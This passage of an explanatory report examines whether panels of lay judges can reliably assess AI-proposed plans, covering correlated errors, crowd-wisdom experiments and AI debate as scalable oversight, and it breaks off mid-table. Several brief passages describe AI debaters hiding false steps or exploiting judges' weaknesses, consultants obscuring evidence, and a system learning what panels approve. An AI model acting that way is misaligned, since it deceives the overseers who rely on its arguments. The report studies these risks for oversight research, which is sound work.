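### Plans that look better than they are

Judges can easily do worse than guessing, which is right half the time, when the worse plan looks better. In Thurstone's model, a judge compares two impressions that vary by chance. Suppose Plan B is better by one unit, but Plan A's references and confident tone make it look 1.25 units better than it is. Judges then see A ahead by 0.25 units on average. If the noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of 2 units, each judge picks B with probability Φ(−0.25/2), or 45 percent. More careful reading that halves the noise but leaves judges just as swayed by the references and tone lowers this to 40 percent. In both cases, a larger panel picks the worse plan more reliably.

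Judges can also be right less than half the time about good proposals that seem unlikely to succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a climate panel asked whether temperatures will rise by exactly 2.3 degrees. Sensible members say no, which is nearly always correct, but they are wrong in the rare case where temperatures do rise by that amount. The same problem arises with research ideas if few of them work and judges therefore reject nearly all of them. A large panel will then reject the good ideas even more reliably than one person would.

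### Why separate voting does not make judges independent

If the hospital seated its judges in nine separate rooms and forbade them to talk, their votes would not influence one another, but the votes would still be correlated because the judges have read the same two plans. The judges may also share assumptions, such as the belief that isolation is what stops an infection from spreading, and circumstances, such as a hot afternoon. When one judge gets the answer wrong, it is more likely that something in the plans misled everybody, and so that the next judge is wrong too.

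Take again the judges who pick the plan with more citations 80 percent of the time, and suppose that plan is the better one in 60 out of 100 pairs. Each judge is right 56 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2). Someone who measured only this 56 percent and applied Condorcet's theorem would expect far too much of a large panel (own calculations):

| Judges | Expected if independent | Actual |
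|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 56% |
| 5 | 61% | 59% |
| 9 | 64% | 60% |
| 101 | 89% | 60% |

The panel can't be more accurate than the citations it relies on. New judges would add more if they brought new evidence. For example, nine nurses who have each tried antiseptic washing on a different ward know more between them than nine people who have read the same description of it.

### The effective number of judges

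For numerical estimates, the cost of shared error has a simple formula. Let each judge forecast next year's infections, and let the judges' errors average zero over many such questions, with variance σ² and correlation r between any two judges. The variance of the average of n estimates is the sum of all variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances, each equal to σ², and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rσ²:

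Variance of the average = (nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²) / n² = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

Independent judges would have a variance of σ² divided by their number. The correlated panel is therefore as good as a smaller independent one, whose size is

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

| Judges | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 6.4 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 25 | 11.4 | 4.3 | 1.9 |
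| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 5 | 2 |

When the correlation r between judges' errors is 0.2, the average of a hundred forecasts is about as accurate as the average of five independent ones. Adding more judges can't make it more accurate than that, because the equivalent number of independent judges can't exceed 1/r. If a single judge's forecast is typically off by ten infections, the average of a hundred is typically off by 4.6, compared with 1.0 if their errors were independent.

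The r in the formula is the correlation between the judges' errors. If their estimates rise and fall together because they are all tracking the truth, that doesn't make the average less accurate. The formula also leaves out any bias that stays the same from question to question. If every judge always guesses five infections too few, their average will be five too low as well, in addition to the error the formula calculates.

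### What survives when votes are correlated

Votes are harder to deal with than averages, because the correlation between pairs of judges doesn't determine how often the majority is right. Consider two panels whose members are each right 60 percent of the time, with a correlation of 0.2 between any two judges' being right. On the first panel, all judges follow the same newspaper on a fifth of the questions and judge independently on the rest. On the second, half the questions are easy, so that each judge is right 82 percent of the time, and half are misleading, so that each is right 38 percent of the time (own calculations):

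| Judges | Panel with a shared newspaper | Panel with misleading questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 67% | 62% |
| 9 | 71% | 61% |
| 101 | 90% | 50% |

The second panel is most accurate with about five members. Adding more barely improves the majority's verdicts on easy questions and keeps making them worse on misleading ones. Kaniovski (2008) proves that, in one of his models, enlarging a jury whose votes are positively correlated can instead reduce accuracy up to a certain size and increase it after that.

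In the 1990s, the economist Krishna Ladha described dependence through correlations between pairs of voters and showed that, in his models, majority decisions are more accurate when votes are less correlated. He also proved a jury theorem for voters whom an observer cannot tell apart, so that only the number of votes on each side matters.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) generalised Condorcet's jury theorem, and their version is the most informative about real panels. They treat votes as independent once everything the judges have in common is held fixed, including their evidence and circumstances. This separates out the cases in which the shared evidence is misleading and each judge's chance of being right is below one half. The theorem allows such cases, provided that a judge's chance of being right exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount.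 For instance, a chance of 80 percent has to be at least as common as a chance of 20 percent.

Under that condition, larger panels are more accurate than smaller ones, but their accuracy can't exceed the share of cases in which the common evidence favors the correct verdict, plus half the share in which it favors neither. The judges who follow citations meet the condition, and their ceiling is 60 percent. The panel with misleading questions doesn't meet it, because its judges often have a 38 percent chance of being right and never a 62 percent chance.

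Large groups can still approach certainty if each judge's errors are correlated with those of only a few others. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) shows that a suitable voting rule converges on the right answer as long as the average covariance between voters becomes small as the group grows. For example, if 1,000 judges form 100 groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 inside each group and none between groups, averaging their estimates is as good as averaging about 182 independent ones (own calculation: 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5)). If the same correlation linked all 1,000 judges, their average would be only as good as that of about two independent estimates.

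### The diversity prediction theorem

Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, uses a different piece of mathematics to argue for diverse groups. Let θ be the true number, s_i the estimate of judge i, and c the average of the estimates. Each judge's error splits into two parts:

s_i − θ = (s_i − c) + (c − θ).

Square both sides and average over the judges. The cross term, 2(s_i − c)(c − θ), averages to zero, because the deviations from an average always add up to zero. This leaves

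average squared error of the judges = variance of their estimates + squared error of the average.

By the diversity prediction theorem, the squared error of the judges' average estimate equals their average squared error minus the variance of their estimates, which Page calls diversity. So the average estimate can't have a larger squared error than the judges have on average, but it can still be worse than the best judge's estimate.

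Suppose three judges forecast 14, 22 and 27 infections, and the true number is 20. Their average forecast is 21, with a squared error of 1. The individual squared errors are 36, 4 and 49, which average 29.7. The forecasts differ from 21 by −7, 1 and 6, so their variance is (49 + 1 + 36) / 3, or 28.7. Subtracting the variance from the average individual squared error gives 1, the squared error of the average forecast.

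More diversity does not always reduce the panel's error, even though diversity is subtracted in the formula. If the third judge says 39 instead of 27, the variance almost quadruples, to 108.7, but the average squared error rises even more, to 133.7. The panel's average is then 25, and its squared error rises from 1 to 25.

Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, makes this objection in general form. Both quantities depend on the same estimates, so we can't assume that raising one leaves the other unchanged. He criticises a lecture in which Page attributed the madness of crowds to like-minded people who are all wrong. The identity doesn't support that, because a crowd with a large error can also be very diverse if its members' average error is even larger. Romaniega acknowledges that Page is more careful elsewhere. In *The Diversity Bonus*, Page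 writes that picking the most diverse group makes even less sense than picking the most accurate individuals.

Diversity helps when individual accuracy stays the same. For judges without a constant bias, the expected variance of their estimates, which measures their diversity, is σ²(1 − r)(n − 1)/n. With σ² fixed, a lower correlation r raises this variance and lowers the error of the average by the same amount, so the theorem and the effective number describe the same effect. Swapping in a less accurate judge can even improve the average. If the true number is 20 and the estimates are 14, 16 and 18, the average is 16. Replacing the most accurate judge, who said 18, with one who says 30 brings the average to 20.

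Before the year is over, however, the hospital knows only how far the estimates are spread. A wide spread means that the individual judges are inaccurate on average, since their average squared error must be at least as large as the variance of their estimates. But the hospital can't tell from the spread whether their errors will cancel out.

### "Diversity trumps ability"

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, make a bolder claim about people who search for a solution together. They give conditions under which an organisation with 1,000 capable applicants does better to hire 20 at random than the 20 with the highest test scores.

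Their first evidence is a simulation in which 2,000 points on a circle each have a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver, or agent, has a list of three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. It checks the points that many steps ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of its three steps leads to one. In a group, each agent continues from where the last one stopped, until none can find a higher value. With steps of up to 12, ten random agents reached an average value of 94.5, compared with 92.6 for the ten individually best agents. With steps of up to 20, the averages were 96.1 and 93.5.

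The theorem is meant to explain such results. It assumes that:

- all agents value solutions in the same way, and exactly one solution is best;
- no agent ever replaces a solution with a worse one;
- no agent finds the best solution from every starting point;
- for every solution except the best, at least one agent would move on to another;
- one agent is better on average than all the others;
- a group stops only where every member is stuck.

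The theorem states that, with probability one, there are group sizes N₁ and N, with N larger, for which N₁ agents drawn at random outperform the best N₁ of N agents drawn at random. A large enough random group contains every agent needed to reach the best solution. Because agents may be drawn more than once, if N is much larger than N₁, the best N₁ agents are all copies of the single best agent and get stuck at the same solutions.

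#### Thompson's objection

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), argued that the theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected. Her counterexample has four solutions, with values 1, 2, 2 and 3. The best agent gets stuck at both solutions of value 2, and the other two agents only move between them. The example satisfies the assumption that some agent can always move on from a solution that isn't the best, but no agent gets from a solution of value 2 to the one of value 3, so the group does no better than its best member. The theorem also needs the assumption that no two solutions have the same value.

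To show that the corrected version is trivial, Thompson imagines six agents, one for each face of a die, and picks agents by rolling it. Fifty rolls almost certainly pick all six. The best fifty agents from 10,000 rolls are almost certainly fifty copies of the best one. So the theorem compares all six agents with the best one working alone, and it assumes that the six together always succeed and that the best one sometimes fails. Real groups differ because an employer can't make copies of applicants, and people can divide the work, as ten people painting a house would.

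Thompson also reran the simulation and found that its agents usually violate the theorem's assumptions, since all of them can get stuck at the second-highest point. When she chose groups with the highest possible diversity score, they did worse than the median random group. She attributed the result to randomness.

#### The replies

Daniel Kuehn replied in 2017 that a simple tie-breaking rule would repair the theorem. According to Romaniega, a critic of the theorem whose account of the exchange is used here, such a rule chooses between the two middle solutions and never reaches the best one. The theorem can be repaired by assuming that, for every solution except the best, some agent can strictly improve on it, but he thinks this makes the theorem even more obvious.

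The philosopher Daniel Singer defended the simulation in a 2019 paper, *Diversity, not randomness, trumps ability*. Thompson's own data give Singer's view some support. The diversity score compares two lists position by position, so it rates the agents (10, 6, 17) and (17, 10, 6) as completely different, although they check the same three distances and get stuck at the same points. A group can therefore score high and still be full of near-duplicates. In the two example groups that Thompson prints, the ten best agents use only 10 of the 20 possible step lengths, while the ten random ones use 19 (own count). The random group therefore stops only at points with higher values than almost all of the next 20, and it is reasonable to call this advantage diversity.

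This defends the explanation of one simulation, not a general rule. When other researchers used smoother landscapes, on which neighbouring solutions have similar values, groups of the best performers did better. Romaniega proves that ability beats diversity when the assumptions are changed so that groups can deadlock and one diverse agent makes a single solution worse. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

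### What a lay panel can count on

Hong and Page's theorem gives the hospital no reason to trust its nine judges' choice between Plan A and Plan B, because the agents in the theorem can always tell whether a new solution is better than the old one, and the judges can't. The idea behind the theorem is better suited to people who are improving a plan and can recognise an improvement. For example, a night nurse may see that nobody will be free to do the washing at 5 a.m., a pharmacist may see that the ointment is out of stock, and each can confirm the other's point.

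For the vote, the hospital has to know how accurate its judges are on questions of this kind. The expert majorities that Wen and colleagues tested did no better than chance. If individual experts were also right about half the time, recruiting ten times as many experts would not have helped.

If the judges do better than chance, making their errors less alike can improve the verdict more than adding judges. Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 count as five independent judges, while a hundred judges with a correlation of 0.2 count as slightly fewer than five. The hospital could give judges different sources, or have some of them read a critique of each plan. But a judge who sees only part of the evidence may also be less accurate, and the verdict is certain to improve only if the judges' accuracy doesn't fall.

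Recruiting people of different ages or professions may reduce shared error, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee it. Hong and Page restrict their claim to differences in how people approach a problem, and warn that groups with diverse identities often have more conflict and less trust. The next section covers experiments on how such groups perform. The task also matters. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, a simulation study, notes that earlier research found diversity more important than ability for estimating quantities, and ability more important for difficult technical problems.

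Irving and Askell proposed testing judges on questions with known answers. These tests can also show how often judges are wrong on the same questions, provided the worse plan looks better about as often in the test as in practice. A test with only honestly written plans would overstate the judges' accuracy and hide their shared errors, especially if the AI system has learned what panels tend to approve.

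## What do diversity, discussion and shared assumptions do to real groups?

A hospital that wants nine judges who make different mistakes can't predict those mistakes, but it can find out the judges' jobs, ages and nationalities and decide whether they talk before they vote. The evidence on how discussion affects a group is far better than the evidence on how its members' backgrounds affect it.

### Four kinds of diversity

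People use the word "diverse" for panels that differ in quite separate ways:

| Kind of diversity | Example on the hospital's panel | What it can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A night nurse and a pharmacist know different facts about the ward | More evidence, and fewer shared errors |
| Method | One judge adds up costs, another looks for the step most likely to fail | Judges catch different mistakes |
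| Values | One judge cares most about infections, another about dignity | A fuller picture of what people can accept |
| Demographic background | Judges differ in age, sex or nationality | For facts and forecasts, whatever information and methods come with it |

Someone who has been a patient in another country may know of a routine that nobody else on the panel has seen. But there is little direct evidence of how often people from different backgrounds bring such knowledge, and the clearest indication concerns values. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between chatbot answers that expressed different values. Preferences varied widely within each country, and substantial numbers of people leaned in each direction the study measured. Nationality alone is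 therefore a poor guide to what a particular judge will prefer, and a hospital would learn more by asking its judges what they know and care about.

Organisers can also test whether a panel's composition matters. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* compares politically balanced crowds of 26 people with crowds selected by party or by a test of analytical thinking, and measures how closely each agrees with professional fact-checkers. The crowds are all the same size, so size can't explain any difference between them.

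### Shared standards and shared assumptions

Judges need some common ground for their votes to be comparable. If three of the nine judges count every positive MRSA test as an infection and the other six count only bloodstream infections, a 6 to 3 vote may reflect only the difference in definitions.

Judges often learn their standards and their assumptions from the same training. A course that teaches nurses how to count infections may also teach them that isolation is the best way to prevent infections. Sharing the definition and the belief makes the judges agree more often. The shared definition also makes their votes easier to combine, but the shared belief can lead them all to the same mistake. It is safest to give judges the same definitions and let them reason in their own way.

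Wikipedia editors hold different opinions but all work under the same written rules about sources and neutrality. In *The wisdom of polarized crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019) analysed millions of edits and found that politically diverse teams produced better articles than like-minded or moderate teams. However, editors choose which articles they work on, so the diverse teams may have differed in other ways. The editors were also improving a text together, which is a different task from voting on a finished one.

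### Seeing other people's estimates

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested what happens when people see one another's estimates but can't talk. In Zurich, 144 students sat in separate cubicles, in groups of 12, and answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. They answered each question five times. Between rounds they saw the group's average, all 12 estimates, or nothing, depending on the question. They earned money only for being close to the truth, so nobody gained by agreeing with the others.

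When students saw other people's estimates, the variance of their own estimates fell sharply, but the error of the combined estimate did not change significantly. By the diversity prediction theorem, the average individual error must then have fallen by about as much as the variance, so seeing the other estimates made students more accurate on average.

To measure the harm in the paper's title, Lorenz and colleagues counted how many estimates they had to go out from the middle of the 12, in both directions, to enclose the true value. After students had seen other people's numbers, it took about one more estimate on each side. The students also became more confident. A hospital manager who collected forecasts this way might receive nine confident numbers close together, with the true value outside their range.

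*The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015), a reply to Lorenz and colleagues, cites more favourable earlier research, in which people made more accurate estimates when given statistics or arguments as feedback than when given no feedback.

Becker, Porter and Centola (2019), in *The wisdom of partisan crowds*, studied groups in which shared assumptions should be especially harmful. Their two online experiments involved 2,240 people, according to the news site Inverse, and everyone in a group supported the same American party. Participants answered questions, saw an average of other members' answers, and could then revise their own. These one-party groups became more accurate, and the two parties' beliefs moved closer together. One possible reason is that people who share a political bias still differ in how much they know, so an average can correct the members who are furthest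 off. Becker notes in George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* that the participants had a motive to be accurate. A group that wants to stir up controversy may behave differently.

### Talking in small groups

In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), Navajas, Niella and colleagues let people exchange reasons as well as numbers. At a live event, 5,180 people wrote down estimates for eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five and discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions alone again.

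In the main comparison, which used the 280 groups with complete data, the average of four group answers had 49 percent less error than the average of all 1,400 members' first estimates. A second try alone does not explain this, because the combined estimates improved by less than 3 percent on questions that people had not discussed.

However, a single group was no better than the average of five separate people. The advantage appeared only when Navajas and colleagues combined several groups. Within each group, discussion brought people's estimates closer together, but the groups moved further apart from one another. The groups' answers were also less biased than the average of their members' first estimates.

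Some invented figures show how these changes work together. Suppose that people's separate estimates are on average 10 units too low. The average of even a million such estimates would still be about 10 units off. Suppose also that group answers are on average only 3 units too low, but vary from group to group with a standard deviation of 15. One group is then typically off by √(3² + 15²), or 15.3 units, which is worse than the large crowd. The average of four groups is typically off by √(3² + 15²/4), or 8.1 units, which is better.

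Navajas and colleagues also checked whether the groups were applying a simple rule, such as taking the median or following the most confident member. None of the seven rules they simulated was as accurate as the real groups. In a second experiment, 100 people rated six descriptions of what they had done, and "We shared arguments and reasoned together" scored highest, averaging 7.7 out of 10. The questions tested general knowledge, so someone in the group might remember a useful fact, such as the height of one storey of a building. A minute's discussion may help less when nobody in the group knows anything relevant about an AI system's plan.

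### A thousand questions

Most of these experiments used a handful of questions, so it is hard to know how widely their results apply. Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019), in *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, asked 1,000 questions on 50 topics, including dog breeds, calorie counts, logic puzzles and future events. They collected about 510,000 answers from 1,707 people online. They took the crowd's answer to be the median for numerical questions and the most popular option for multiple-choice questions.

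On a typical single question, the crowd's answer ranked at the 66th percentile of individual answers for numbers and the 60th for multiple choice. Over all 20 questions on a subject, the crowd ranked at about the 86th percentile, because individuals who did well on one question often did badly on the next. Where some people were consistently good, as with the populations of countries, the crowd gained less, and a stable minority of individuals beat it. A hospital that asks for one decision will get less from a crowd than one that asks for many, and it should look for people with a good record before relying on the average.

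Simoiu and colleagues also assigned some participants to see the crowd's current answer before giving their own. The share of multiple-choice questions that the crowd got right fell from 72 to 67 percent. If the first three people answered badly, the crowd did not recover. On numerical questions, the crowd's average rank worsened from 66 to 63, but its average relative error improved from 22 to 19 percent. Showing people only the three most recent answers caused no significant harm.

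### Why the results seem to conflict

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | What people received from others | Own answer first? | Type of question | Effect on the group's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz and colleagues | Estimates or their average | Yes | Numbers | Little change |
| Becker and colleagues (2019) | Averages from the same party | Yes | Numbers | Better |
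| Navajas and colleagues | Arguments, face to face | Yes | Numbers | Much better across several groups |
| Simoiu and colleagues | The crowd's current answer | No | Numbers and multiple choice | Worse on multiple choice, mixed on numbers |

When people write down their own answers first, the group at least starts with everything its members know. In the experiment by Simoiu and colleagues, later participants could copy an early mistake without forming a view of their own.

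The type of question matters just as much. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021), in *The Crowd Classification Problem*, found that exchanging opinions before a yes-or-no vote usually makes the majority larger, whether or not it is right. People in the majority have little reason to switch, so most of those who change their vote come from the minority. This can happen even when people discuss numbers and the numbers improve. Suppose the hospital can afford Plan B if the washing takes fewer than ten extra nursing hours a day, and the true figure is eight. Five judges estimate the hours, talk, and estimate again (own example):

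| | Five estimates | Average | Judges who think it takes too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before talking | 4, 9, 11, 12, 24 | 12 | 3 of 5 |
| After talking | 7, 10.5, 11, 12, 14.5 | 11 | 4 of 5 |

The average has moved towards the truth, but the second judge's estimate has crossed the limit of ten, so one more judge now votes the wrong way. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith conclude that groups that have to vote should keep their members independent, while groups that can decide in some other way may benefit from talking. The make-up of the group may matter too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that when panels judged debates between AI systems, correct minorities gave in more often than incorrect ones on panels of similar judges, and less often on diverse panels.

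The effect of discussion also depends on who has the most influence. A common view is that groups do best when everyone has an equal say. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, show that this holds only for some sets of estimates. In their model, one randomly chosen member has extra influence ω, between 0 and 1:

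group's estimate = ω × (that member's estimate) + (1 − ω) × (average of all estimates).

Suppose the true number is 100 and five people guess 80, 90, 100, 110 and 1,000. Their average is 276. If ω is one third and the influential member is one of the four who guessed close to 100, the group's estimate falls to between 211 and 221. If the influential member is the one who guessed 1,000, it rises to 517 (own example). So one dominant member brings the group closer to the truth in four of the five cases, but makes the error much larger in the fifth. Without such extreme guesses, giving everyone an equal say is usually better.

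Almaatouq and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. Extreme guesses are common. When Lorenz and colleagues asked people to estimate the number of murders in Switzerland, the average first estimate was 838 and the median was 170, while the true number was 198. Taking the median protects a group from wild guesses without giving anyone extra influence.

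A hospital that can recruit 20 people to make a forecast could have each of them write down a number, discuss it in groups of five, and then average the four groups' results. If they are choosing between two plans instead, the hospital should collect their votes before anyone talks.

### When a minority knows better

Independent voting doesn't help if most judges start with the same false belief. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a way to find the right answer even then. Organisers ask each judge for an answer and a prediction of how the other judges will answer. They then choose the answer that is more popular than the judges predicted, called the "surprisingly popular" answer. For example, many people wrongly think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. People who know it is Harrisburg also know that others make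 this mistake, while people who answer Philadelphia expect nearly everyone to agree with them, so Harrisburg gets more votes than predicted.

Take the hospital's vote of 6 to 3 for Plan A, and suppose Plan B is really better. The method has four steps:

1. Each judge chooses a plan. Plan A gets 67 percent of the votes and Plan B gets 33 percent.
2. Each judge predicts the share of votes for Plan A. The six who chose A predict 81 percent, and the three who chose B predict 74 percent.
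3. The hospital averages the predictions: (6 × 81 + 3 × 74) / 9 is about 79 percent for Plan A, which leaves 21 percent for Plan B.
4. Plan B got 12 points more than predicted, so the hospital chooses Plan B.

This works because the predictions show how many votes Plan A would get on looks alone. Suppose the judges all understand that A looks better on paper. They expect a share a of the votes to go to Plan A if it really is better, and a smaller share b if it isn't. A judge who thinks that A is better with probability x will predict

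x × a + (1 − x) × b,

which always lies between b and a. If Plan B is better, the actual share is about b, which is below the predictions. If Plan A is better, the actual share is about a, which is above them. The method can therefore find the right answer even when b is well over half and the majority is wrong. In the example, a is 8/9 and b is 6/9, and the judges began with a 60 percent belief in Plan A.

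With only nine judges, though, chance can easily push the actual share away from a or b. These are the results for judges who vote and predict as in the example (own calculation):

| | Majority is right | Surprisingly popular answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A is better | 99.9% | 74% |
| Plan B is better | 14% | 86% |

The method corrects most wrong majorities, but it also overturns about a quarter of correct ones. Larger panels reduce both kinds of error.

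More judges don't help if the assumptions behind the method are false. If nobody knows anything relevant, Plan A gets the same share of votes whether or not it is better, so a equals b and the comparison has no meaning. This may well apply to the research ideas that Wen and colleagues tested, where expert majorities did no better than chance. A false rumour can also lead the method to the wrong answer. If three of the nine judges have read that the antiseptic is dangerous and the other six have never heard this, opposition to washing will be more common than the panel predicted. Judges who know the rule can also help their favourite plan by predicting few votes for it. Questions of acceptability have no right answer for the method to find, so a surprisingly popular plan is just one with more supporters than people expected.

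### Varied judges need varied proposals

Even a well-chosen panel can only respond to the proposals it sees. Zhang and colleagues, mainly at Meta, examined this for chatbot answers, using 60 everyday requests they had written, such as for travel tips or help with writing. For most requests, they prepared one answer at each end of a scale of values and one balanced answer. They used two scales, one from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and one from economic and physical security to individual self-expression. Each of the 15,000 participants saw 20 of the requests and chose among these three answers and a standard answer from one of Meta's Llama models.

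The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, which matched the preferences of only 41 percent of the people. When a model gave four answers to one request, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15 percent of cases on average, and security in 30 percent. An AI judge labelled the answers, and its labels matched the researchers' own 80 to 91 percent of the time. The participants may also look more divided than they would in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the answers shown to them to bring out differences in values. But the models' answers were too similar for either the judge's errors or this design to explain most of the gap.

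Similar answers hide the differences between judges. Suppose five of the hospital's nine judges dislike isolation and four favour it. If the AI system offers two isolation plans, one clearly written and one confusing, all nine may choose the clear one. The hospital might take this 9 to 0 vote to mean that everyone accepts isolation. If the system offered the clear isolation plan against a washing plan, the same judges would split 5 to 4. Recruiting more varied judges wouldn't change the first result, because no judge could vote against isolation.

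Zhang and colleagues showed that this also limits what a model can learn. They had an AI judge pick answers as someone with one fixed set of values would, then trained models on its choices. The trained models hardly changed when the judge chose among ordinary answers, even when those answers came from 21 different models. The researchers then asked a single model to write four answers at once "that represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets containing an answer that reflected traditional values from 15 to 60 percent, and the share containing one that reflected security values from 30 to 53 percent. When models were trained on choices from these sets, the AI judge preferred their answers to the original model's in about 70 to 90 percent of comparisons.

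They used the same approach to build Community Alignment, a public collection of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people from the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 requests, at least ten people judged the same set of answers, so researchers can see how a group divided. In 44 percent of the comparisons, people also explained their choice, which can help researchers tell differences in values from factual mistakes.

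A hospital can copy the method by asking the AI system for plans that make different demands on patients and staff, including one without isolation or washing by strangers. This would show more clearly what people can accept, but it wouldn't make any plan more likely to work, because a model can write four plans that reflect different values but share the same mistaken assumption about how MRSA spreads.

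## Do judges decide better after two AI systems argue opposite sides?

Instead of asking for more varied plans, the hospital could have one copy of an AI system argue for Plan A and another for Plan B in front of the nine judges before they vote. Experiments suggest that such debates help people judge questions of fact somewhat better, but the gain is smaller and less certain than it appears from the best-known figures.

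### Debate and consultancy

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. A typical debate has four steps:

1. The organisers choose a question with two possible answers and assign one answer to each debater.
2. Both debaters write an opening argument without seeing the other's.
3. They read each other's arguments and reply, usually for two more rounds.
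4. A judge who has read the whole exchange picks an answer.

Supporters of debate hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. Suppose the debater for Plan A claims that every large trial favours isolating carriers. The opponent can point to the trial in 74 intensive care units that found the opposite, so the judge only has to check one trial instead of the whole medical literature. The first debater then has to explain that trial away without contradicting anything said earlier. If honest debaters usually win this way, developers could make AI systems more honest by training them to win debates. This approach fails if a debater can hide the false step in an argument too complicated to untangle, or can exploit the judges' weaknesses, which a later section covers.

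Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for a single assigned answer and the judge can question it. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant gets half the questions right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens consultancy to someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer. It also reports that many human judges went wrong because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. But an ordinary chatbot isn't told to defend wrong answers half the time, so consultancy is an easy baseline for debate to beat.

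### What the debaters know and the judge doesn't

Early successes came from experiments in which the debaters had information the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), language models argued about a text the judge could not read. Human judges in that experiment reached up to 88 percent accuracy, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while stronger consultants (single models arguing without an opponent) made them less accurate, because judges believed a strong consultant more often whether or not it was right.

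In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate on a much wider range of tasks, with weaker language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy, but they call consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant is wrong so often. A harder test is to compare judges after a debate with judges answering alone. On that test, debate gave no consistent advantage when judges had the same information as the debaters. A later study of AI judges, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

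Debate is therefore most promising on the hospital's factual question, because the AI system may have information about infection-control trials that the nine judges lack. It has no such advantage in forecasting next year's infections on a ward it has never seen, and debating the forecast won't create one.

### Ten unfamiliar topics

Carro and colleagues tested debate in 2026 on 507 people and ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about, such as mirror-image versions of biological molecules. Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that engineers had built reliable supersonic aircraft or that they never had. They then answered a more specific question, whose false answer always fitted the false general statement. In this example, the two answers were that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s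 and so damaged an existing market, or that it had only paid for research into such flights and then given up.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, then debated the specific question for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. The copies did not know what the judge believed. After the debate, the judge answered the question again.

About half the people in each condition started with the wrong general belief. The natural split was already close to this, and the researchers randomly removed some responses where it was uneven. The balance lets them see whether debate corrects false beliefs or undermines true ones. However, the average scores don't describe the general public on topics where most people start with the same belief, whether right or wrong.

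Among the 92 people who only read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. Yet consultancy raised people's average confidence more, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with 58 to 68 for debate.

### Is 57.6 percent better than guessing?

The 16-point increase in accuracy is statistically significant, but accuracy started below the 50 percent expected from guessing. If all 92 people had ignored the debate and tossed a coin for their second answer, accuracy would still have risen by almost nine points on average. The final score, 53 right answers out of 92, is not significantly above 50 percent (p is about 0.18, own calculation).

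However, people switched to the right answer more often than random second guesses would explain. Nineteen switched from wrong to right and only four from right to wrong. Since 54 people had started out wrong and 38 right, random switching would have sent 13 or 14 of those 23 people to the right answer. The chance of 19 or more doing so at random is about 1 in 70 (own calculation), so the debates probably conveyed something true.

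Two other groups also read debates on the question they were answering, and gave a second answer before going on to a discussion. Their results make the estimate more precise (totals and intervals are own calculations):

| What people did | People | Right before | Right after | 95 percent interval for "after" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 48 to 68 |
| Read a debate, later talked with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 55 to 71 |
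| Read a debate, later talked with AI judges | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 45 to 64 |
| All who read a debate | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% | 53 to 64 |
| Questioned a consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 38 to 60 |

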